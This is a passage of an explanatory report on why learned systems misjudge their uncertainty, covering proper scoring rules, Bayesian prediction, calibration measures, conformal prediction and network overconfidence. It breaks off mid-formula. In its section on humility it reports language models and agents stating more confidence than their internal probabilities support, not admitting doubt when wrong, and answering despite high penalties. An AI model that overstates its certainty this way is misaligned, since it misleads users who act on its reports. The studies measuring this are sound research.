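# Why learned systems misjudge their own uncertainty, and what Bayesian and causal methods can bound

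## What a learned system's uncertainty is

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples, then use it on new cases. Most such systems today are neural networks, and most of them output probabilities. A network that reads eye scans might output "diseased, 30%", and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. People act on these probabilities. A doctor who sees a 30% chance of retinal disease will probably order tests that she would skip at 0.1%.

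A learned system's confidence often does not match what the data support. This report covers why training so seldom produces confidence that fits the evidence. It also covers whether we can put limits on what a learned system may predict or do by using Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over rival explanations of the data, or causal models, which describe what happens when somebody intervenes. If we can, the premises those limits need matter a great deal.

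### From examples to probabilities

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses the example of a network that reads handwritten zip codes. Given a picture of one digit, the network gives each of the ten possible answers a score between zero and one, and the scores add up to one. These scores form a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a system assigns to the possible answers for a given input. When the answer is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the network can instead compute the parameters of a probability distribution, like its centre and width, as in the University of Cambridge's *Probabilistic deep learning* notes.

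Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a function that assigns a penalty to each prediction based on the correct answer. The training procedure searches for the network with the lowest average penalty over the examples. That average only estimates the expected penalty on new cases, which is what matters. So the network that does best on the examples will normally not be the best one available for new cases, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out.

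Classifiers are usually trained with the log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Language models are trained with the same loss, applied to the next word of a text.

### Why true probabilities score best

A learned system can output ten numbers that add up to one without those numbers being meaningful as probabilities. A property of the training loss gives reason to hope that they are. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score forecasts so that forecasters could not gain by misreporting their beliefs.

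Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution Q but reports P. Write S(P, Q) for the penalty she should then expect. The scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting one's true probabilities is the best strategy and the only best one. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, count rewards instead of penalties, so their inequality runs the other way.)

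Say the chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The penalty for an honest report of 0.7 is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table gives the expected penalty for other reports and other scores.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
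|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster minimizes the expected Brier score or log loss by reporting the true probability. Absolute error is an improper score because it lacks this property. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster minimizes the expected absolute error by reporting 100%.

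Waghmare and Ziegel also show that, with a strictly proper score, the expected penalty over all inputs is lowest exactly when the forecast for each input equals the true conditional distribution of the answer. So a network trained on log loss would output true probabilities if it had unlimited data from a fixed source, were flexible enough to represent those probabilities, and reached the minimum loss in training. Real training meets none of these conditions in full. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that got two test pictures wrong, giving 83% to "typewriter keyboard" on one and 88% to "stone wall" on the other. Two errors prove little, since a forecaster who says 83% should be wrong about one time in six. Testing calibration, which means checking whether events given 83% happen 83% of the time, takes many cases.

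### Bayes' rule

Ordinary training ends with one network, which amounts to one explanation of the data. A Bayesian learner keeps many. Call each complete hypothesis about how the data arise a theory. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each theory before the data come in. Each theory also has a likelihood, the probability it gives to the data that did come in. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the theory afterwards:

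P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data).

The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over all the theories, and it makes the posteriors add up to one.

In a hall of slot machines, three in four are stingy and pay out on 20% of plays, while the rest are generous and pay out on 60%. A player picks a machine at random, plays once, and wins. The prior for "generous" is 0.25 and the likelihood of a win is 0.6, which multiply to 0.15. For "stingy" the product is 0.75 × 0.2, also 0.15. The products are equal, so each type has a posterior probability of 50%. If she plays the same machine again and wins, these posteriors become the new priors. The products are then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "generous" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "stingy", so the probability of "generous" rises to 75%.

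To predict, the learner averages the theories' forecasts, weighting each by its theory's current probability. The player's forecast of a win starts at 30% and rises to 40% after one win and 50% after two. The lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* contrast this with "plug-in" prediction, which uses only the best theory. The slides also prove that the average is the best forecast the learner can make, judged by its own probabilities, under two demanding assumptions, that the true theory is among those considered and that the prior is reasonable.

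### Two coins, one forecast

After two wins the forecast is 50%, although neither theory puts the chance of a win at 50%. The forecast alone doesn't show how it was derived. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this clearly with a pair of coins.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The right forecast for the first toss of either coin is 50% heads. If the trick coin lands heads, the likelihoods are 1 for "two heads" and 0 for "two tails", so the posterior for "two heads" rises from one half to 1 and every later toss is certain to land heads. The forecast for the fair coin stays at 50% however many times it is tossed.

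The difference does appear in a forecast for two tosses together, known as a joint prediction:

| Coin | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Trick | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

It also changes what one should do. Suppose a player has ten tosses, may choose a coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. If she only tosses the fair coin, she gets five heads on average. If she tosses the trick coin first, she can keep using it after a head or switch to the fair coin after a tail. Half the time she gets ten heads, and half the time she gets a tail and then an average of 4.5 heads from the other nine tosses, so her overall average is 7.25. Single-toss forecasts alone give her no reason to try this strategy, because they are the same for both coins.

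A proper score on single tosses doesn't help either, because 50% is the right forecast for both coins and has a log loss of 0.69 either way. Mistaking the trick coin for a fair one increases the loss only if we score the tosses in pairs. The loss is then 1.39 per pair, compared with 0.69 for the right joint forecast.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a service must recommend two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown user. Two others each have a 50% chance, but one is almost sure to please the first type and the other is almost sure to please the second. If the service considers each film's forecast separately, it picks the 62% pair, and the user likes neither film about 13% of the time, whereas the 50% pair would almost always include a film the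 user likes.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process produces the outcomes (how to define the latter precisely is disputed). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but can look the word up in a dictionary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide now and has no other options. It does matter if she can wait, refuse to decide, or gather more information.

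Ordinary networks output forecasts for one case at a time. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) observes that such forecasts do not separate real ambiguity from a shortage of data. Even methods designed to represent uncertainty can look alike until their predictions for several cases are scored together. Osband and colleagues compared seven tuned methods on artificial problems. All seven had accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6%, but their errors ranged from 0.95 to 1.37 when ten predictions were scored together.

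### When the cases change

Unlike the cases discussed so far, new cases often come from a different source than the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter, where it meets snow. Engineers can prepare for snow if they expect it, but shifts that nobody foresaw are hard to handle.

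A proper score no longer supports a network's forecasts under distribution shift, because the expected penalty is an average over the inputs that the training source produces. If that source never produces snow, the network's output on snow does not affect the average, so the score does not favor any output there over another. The output will still look like a forecast. Rudner and Toner give the example of a bug splattered across a zip code. The network's ten scores must still add up to one, because it has no way to express "none of the above". Adding that option would require examples of everything that might fall under it, which developers do not have.

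### What humility would require

The term "epistemic humility", which comes from the study of human character, is increasingly used in discussions of learned systems' uncertainty. In *Computer Says*, an editorial on medical AI, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma describe it as a disposition to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and a willingness to share them. They deny that a machine can have virtues, and apply the term only to how its outputs behave. They also exclude false modesty. A system that hedges when the evidence is very strong misleads its users too.

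A learned system should represent its ignorance, report it, and act on it, for instance by abstaining. These requirements are separate from accuracy. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that a system can be accurate and still overstate its certainty, or can make something up and properly flag it as unverified. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, the most accurate model in autumn 2026 was Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

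The coins show that a single probability of 50% cannot represent the difference. A system can also fail to report uncertainty that it does represent. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four language models multiple-choice questions and compared the confidence each model stated in words with the probability it had internally placed on its answer. The study measured how often a right answer got a higher value than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Internal probabilities scored 62% to 80%, while stated confidence scored 51% to 68%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

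Something similar happens in agents, which are language models equipped with tools such as web search. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions where the underlying model held a confident but wrong belief. It scored separately whether the agent noticed a conflict, followed it up, and admitted remaining doubt to the user. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% at noticing conflicts on one benchmark, but when its final answer was wrong, it often didn't admit doubt. On another benchmark, adding a short instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted doubt from 1.6% to 60.7%. Accuracy fell from 30% to 23%, though the paper did not test whether that drop was more than noise.

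A system's choices to answer or abstain can be compared with a simple rule. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and an abstention scores 0. With confidence c, answering scores c − (1 − c)λ on average, which is at least zero when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). If a mistake loses 10 points, the system should answer only when it is at least 91% sure, and if a mistake loses 100, only when it is 99% sure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told a range of models the penalty, which went up to 100, and found that they still answered almost everything. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% but scored −0.69 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. When the researchers used the model's stated confidence to apply the rule for it, the score rose to almost exactly zero, which is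 what it would have scored by always abstaining.

That gain measures the loss from failing to act on stated confidence. On the same exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85%, far above its accuracy, and the outside rule raised its score only from −0.78 to −0.46. The rest of the loss came from the stated confidence being wrong, and no decision rule that takes it at face value can recover that loss.

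Confidence does appear to influence what these models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence and internal probabilities each helped predict abstention in all four models tested, and that altering an internal signal tied to stated confidence shifted one model's abstentions. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident and still use the same threshold whether the penalty for a mistake is one point or a hundred.

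## Calibration and coverage guarantees

The usual test of whether a system's stated confidence deserves trust is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which she gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them, and this holds for every p she uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every forecast v,

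where x is the input, p(x) is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the average of y over all inputs with forecast v, which is simply how often the event happens there.

### Measuring the error

Real forecasters rarely meet this condition exactly. The most popular measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average, over all cases, of the absolute difference between the forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Here is an invented record of 100 days.

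| Forecast of rain | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. The forecasts are too extreme at both ends, which indicates overconfidence.

For a network that chooses among many answers, full calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities, and checking it takes a great many cases. Researchers often settle for top-label calibration, which considers only the answer the network ranks highest. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that this doesn't show whether the smaller probabilities are meaningful.

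A small change in forecasts can also change the ECE sharply. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A forecaster who says 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If she improves her forecasts slightly, to 49% for the first and 51% for the second, the ECE rises to 0.49. Engineers usually sort forecasts into bins before measuring the ECE, but the result then depends on the bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero, while with an even number, a boundary at 50% separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

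The ECE is the largest possible average of weight × (y − forecast) when each forecast value can have any weight between −1 and 1. In the example, the weights that give this maximum are −1 for 49% and +1 for 51%. One repair is the smooth calibration error, which uses the same definition but allows weights to change no faster than the forecasts do. The two weights can then differ by at most 0.02, and the error falls below 0.005.

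### Calibrated and uninformative

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

The average Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, and the refinement score measures what calibration misses. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the outcomes, so it is low when the forecasts sort days into nearly all wet and nearly all dry. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the split with weather that alternates between rain and sun. Forecasting 100% on rainy days and 0% on sunny days is calibrated, and so is forecasting 50% every day, but the refinement scores are 0 and 0.25. In a climate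 with 30% rainy days, the same arithmetic gives the following:

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 40% every day | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Says 10% on half the days and 50% on the rest, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper scoring rule splits into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecaster tells cases apart. A proper score therefore depends on both, whereas a calibration test measures only calibration.

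Refinement combines chance with a failure to separate cases that differ. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. It is calibrated, since 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one subgroup might have it, and only 20% in another. If the subgroups are equally large, each person's forecast is off by 0.4, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the Brier score. This is called the grouping loss. Chance adds another 0.08, for a total of 0.24. Recalibrating the classifier would not reduce the grouping loss, because the classifier is already calibrated.

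Grouping loss can't be measured directly because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compute a lower bound by dividing the cases with the same score into regions by their features and comparing how often the event happens in each region. If cases with a score of 70% split evenly into regions with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01, and variation inside the regions may add more. They detected grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

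A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the forecaster to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A cancer classifier might have to be calibrated for women, for smokers, and for women who smoke. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is feasible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor hardly more complex than the description of the groups. Multicalibration can also make a predictor more informative. Gopalan and Hu report that, with a rich enough collection, one multicalibrated predictor can perform about as well as any predictor in a class of alternatives, under many loss functions at once.

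Jessica Hullman (2024), in *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe*, doubts that multicalibration carries over easily to practice. It needs a lot of data, especially when cases have many features. Twenty yes-or-no features already define about a million combinations. She cites medical researchers who regard calibration for every combination of patient features as utopian.

### What a decision-maker gains

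Gopalan and Hu prove that a person who sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than treat it as the true probability, whatever the losses from each outcome. They also prove that only calibrated forecasts have this property for every decision. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying it is the better choice when p is at least 10%. Someone who sees only a calibrated forecast should therefore carry the umbrella when the forecast is at least 10%.

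Listeners who trust the forecaster who always says 30% therefore carry umbrellas every day and lose an average of 0.07 per day, the least they can lose given only her forecasts. If she always said 5% in the same climate, trusting listeners would never carry one and would lose an average of 0.27. The difference, 0.20, is the extra loss from trusting a miscalibrated forecast in this decision. Across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest such extra loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The 100-day record above has an ECE of 0.09, so taking its forecasts literally adds at most 0.18 per day to anyone's loss in these decisions.

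The condition that a decision-maker sees only the forecast is strong. In *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), Hullman objects that institutions keep a human expert in the loop because they expect her to know things the model doesn't. A doctor, for example, has talked to the patient. Forecasts that are calibrated on the model's data may not be enough for someone with extra information to find the best policy. Hullman also notes that doctors can be liable for single decisions, and calibration provides no guarantees about those. The ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* likewise argues that a calibrated model lets one estimate the average loss over many cases, but that this does not make it useful for deciding each one.

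### Calibration against any sequence

The cases so far have come from a fixed source. A weather forecaster who issues one forecast a day can't assume this, and in principle she could face the worst possible sequence of weather. If her method is deterministic, an opponent who can work out her forecast and choose the weather can always defeat her. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes a strategy in which the opponent makes it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

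Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who randomises her forecasts can guarantee that her calibration error shrinks towards zero. This holds even if an opponent chooses the weather, as long as the opponent can't see that day's forecast first. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the paper took seven years to get published because journals kept replying that the result could not be true.

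In his own short proof, Hart treats the forecasts as a game of T days between a forecaster and a rainmaker. He assumes for the moment that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. She then knows the chance of rain each day and can announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to her error. The frequency of rain also differs from its probability by chance, but over N³ days this adds at most another 1/(2N) on average. Her expected error is therefore at most 1/N.

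The forecaster doesn't actually know the rainmaker's strategy, so the proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers finite games in which both players may randomise. If she has a good enough reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, the theorem implies that she also has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. So some randomised way of forecasting has an expected error of at most 1/N against any weather. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 days, and 0.01 takes a million. The proof does not construct the strategy, though Hart points to other work that does.

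Multiplying this ECE bound by the number of days, T, gives a bound on total error that grows like T^(2/3). Nobody improved on that exponent until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below two thirds, about 0.663. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives the known lower bound as T^0.544, so a wide gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent reduces the average error after a million days only from 0.0100 to 0.0095.

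Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian has to expect her own forecasts to be calibrated. But Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieves calibration without any theory of the weather, so a long calibrated record is poor evidence that a forecaster understands the weather. Hullman contrasts good individual decisions with calibration achieved through "clever posthoc error accounting".

Foster and Hart prove that someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast has no regret in the long run, for any bounded payoffs. Regret here means what she could have gained by switching, at each forecast value, to some other action. They also discuss how to calibrate an expert's forecasts without losing the expert's skill. Whenever the expert says 70%, the new forecast is the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert said 70%. In the long run, the Brier score of the new forecasts is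 no worse than the refinement component of the expert's Brier score.

### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Some users want a range instead of a probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. Split conformal prediction can turn any trained predictor into one that outputs ranges with guaranteed coverage. For example, engineers aiming for 90% coverage might keep 99 patients with known outcomes out of the training data.

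1. Train the network on the other patients, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the 99 patients, compute a score, here the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual fall in blood pressure.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report the network's prediction plus or minus q.

If q is 4 mmHg and the network predicts a fall of 12, the range is 8 to 16. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the network gave the right label. The output is then the set of labels whose score would be at most q.

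The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. Add the new patient's score, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99. Assume that the 100 patients are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest of the hundred. The range contains the true value exactly when the new score is at most q, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 90. The probability of that is 90/100. (Ties can only raise it.)

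This argument holds for any network and any data distribution. A bad network has large errors on the 99 patients, so q is large and the ranges are wide, but they still cover 90%. The method does need enough calibration cases. With only eight, step 3 requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the range has to be infinite.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration patients the engineers might have drawn. With 99 patients in a set, the coverage from any one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

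Exchangeability fails if the new patients come from a different hospital, if the disease changes over time, or if doctors use the network's output to decide whom to treat and so change which patients turn up later. For the same reason, calibrating a self-driving car's predictions in San Francisco does not guarantee their coverage in a Boston winter.

### Average coverage and the individual case

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average across the population. If the ranges cover 98% of cases in nine tenths of the population and 18% in the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The method meets a 90% guarantee, but for patients in the smaller group, the ranges miss the true value 82% of the time. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor whose statements are right 95% of the time overall could be wrong about every patient under 25.

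Each patient would like conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage for people with exactly her features. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk (2012) and of Lei and Wasserman (2014) on this guarantee. Under this theorem, if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

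The intuition is that, when features vary continuously, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Outcomes for people exactly like her could be anything without affecting the data, and a method that has to work for every distribution must allow for that. The methods that meet this requirement are useless, such as reporting a range that includes every number 90% of the time and an empty range the other 10%.

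Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker demand, 90% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 1% of all cases, so even if they all fall on the same tenth of the population, that tenth still gets 90% coverage. But the ranges become much wider, because with 99 calibration patients, q is now the largest error seen instead of the 90th smallest. They proved that when features vary continuously, no method that guarantees this coverage for every distribution and every such subgroup can do essentially better than this kind of solution. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

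Guarantees are feasible for groups chosen in advance, much as in multicalibration. An engineer can run the procedure separately for each age group, such as patients under 25 and those from 25 to 35. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a q for each group and give each patient the largest q among her groups. This produces useful ranges as long as the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data, but the guarantee covers only the groups chosen in advance.

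*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the value of conformal prediction sets for human decisions elusive, because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a decision-maker's goals. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to weigh the outcomes inside the range against each other, but a coverage guarantee doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

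### Repairs for shift

Engineers can manage some kinds of shift because they know what changes. In the earlier example, with 98% coverage on easy cases and 18% on hard ones, overall coverage drops from 90% to 58% if hard cases grow from a tenth to half of the population. If the engineers had calibrated the two groups separately, each would have 90% coverage, and overall coverage would stay at 90% whatever the mix, as long as the distribution of cases within each group stayed the same.

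Weighted conformal prediction extends the idea to inputs that don't fall into clear groups. If the new source produces some kind of input three times as often as the old one, the engineers count each calibration case of that kind three times when they compute q. They have to know or estimate these ratios, and the relation between inputs and outcomes must be the same in both sources. Weighting can't correct for snow if the calibration data contain no examples of it.

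Adaptive conformal inference applies to a stream of cases where the true answer arrives after each prediction. The system widens its next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success, with the steps balanced so that about 10% of predictions miss in the long run. Like Foster and Vohra's result, this guarantee holds for any sequence and has a similar weakness. The system could miss every case during a bad week and still reach the 10% average by later giving ranges that are far too wide.

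### Does calibration settle epistemic uncertainty?

It can be argued that calibration is all we need from a forecaster. Gopalan and Hu show that if we replace each outcome in a calibrated forecaster's record with the toss of a coin weighted to match her forecast, the pairs of forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution. So nobody who sees only the forecasts and outcomes can tell her probabilities from the true ones, and nobody who acts on the forecasts alone can do better than to believe them. If her uncertainty about the process that generates the outcomes makes no difference to either result, she seems to have dealt with it.

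Hullman takes up this argument in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* and finds it still unsatisfying, because a calibrated forecast does not summarise what the forecaster knows. A Bayesian can report a second-order distribution, which spreads probability over possible forecasts, and reduce it to a single number if needed, but the distribution cannot be recovered from that number. She concedes that reporting the distribution is hard to defend to anyone who judges forecasts purely by their average loss, since that loss depends only on the single number. There is also no true second-order distribution to check the report against. She still sees scientific value in reporting it, for communicating beliefs and diagnosing model failures.

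The coins from the previous section support her side. "50% heads" is calibrated for both the fair coin and the trick coin, although only the trick coin is worth investigating. Coverage doesn't distinguish them either, because a 90% set for the first toss has to contain both heads and tails, whichever coin it is. Trivedi and Nord (2025) argue more generally in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that conformal prediction gives valid coverage but cannot isolate the part of the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

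Good calibration is also weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable where data are scarce. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. All six were well calibrated, but none of the four deep-learning methods consistently reported more uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. Inputs that the training source seldom produces barely affect the result of a calibration test or a proper score. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, warn that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only when new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

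Grefsrud and colleagues argue that calibration and caution can conflict when data are scarce. After a single observation, the observed frequency of an event is either 0% or 100%. This estimate is unbiased, which is what they mean by calibrated, but it is far too confident. A learner who initially considers all frequencies equally likely would estimate 67% after seeing the event once, which is biased towards 50% but much more sensible.

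Richer data can close part of the gap. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider a model that estimates from an X-ray a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scans given this forecast might all be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. If each scan comes with one doctor's label, the labels split evenly either way, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases.

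Two independent labels per scan reveal whether a group of scans is ambiguous or clear, because doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues build on this to define higher-order calibration. A model that satisfies it predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%", and the mixture must match the true one among all cases that get the same prediction. The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those cases. The method requires repeated labels, which are available when several experts can judge the same image, but not for health outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

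## Why trained networks and language models are often overconfident

Log loss is a proper score, so a network that minimised it on unlimited data would be calibrated. Real networks train on limited data, where minimising log loss can make them overconfident. Later stages of language model training replace log loss with rewards that are usually not proper scores.

### Fitting the training data too closely

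Neural networks of the early 2000s were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer, more accurate networks were not. The researchers trained LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and ResNet, a newer 110-layer design, to sort small photographs into 100 categories. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for ResNet. ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

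A large network can get almost every training image right, and further training can then reduce the log loss by making the network more confident. Raising the probability of a right answer from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. This does no harm on the training images, where almost all the answers are right. But suppose the network is 99% confident on new images and right on only 80% of them. If we score its confidence as a forecast of whether the answer is right, the average log loss is 0.93, compared with 0.50 for a confidence of 80%.

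Guo and colleagues found that late in the training of one ResNet, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse. Engineers who keep the most accurate version of a network may therefore keep an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with a smaller penalty on large weights, but they do not claim that these factors caused it.

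The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, is very simple. A classifier's last step turns a raw score z for each answer into a probability. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T, the temperature, before that step:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all answers j).

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% at the ordinary setting, T = 1, and 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0% at T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on images kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second. For the 110-layer ResNet, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images.

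The fact that one number repaired so much suggests the network was too confident nearly everywhere, by a similar factor. But the repair relies on new images coming from the same source as the held-out ones. It also can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one if the network gives both the same scores.

Later work found a weaker link between size and overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration declined less with size than that of older designs. Language models are far larger, yet they are often well calibrated after pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Pretraining typically goes through most of its text only about once, so models probably have less chance to become confident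 about memorised examples.

### How good prediction leads to false statements

Pretrained language models nevertheless make false statements in a confident tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this would happen even if the training text contained no falsehoods. They compare generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. The judge sees a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half come at random from a list of E plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge, if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The two error rates then satisfy

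generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the 1/E threshold and how often those same statements occur in the training source.

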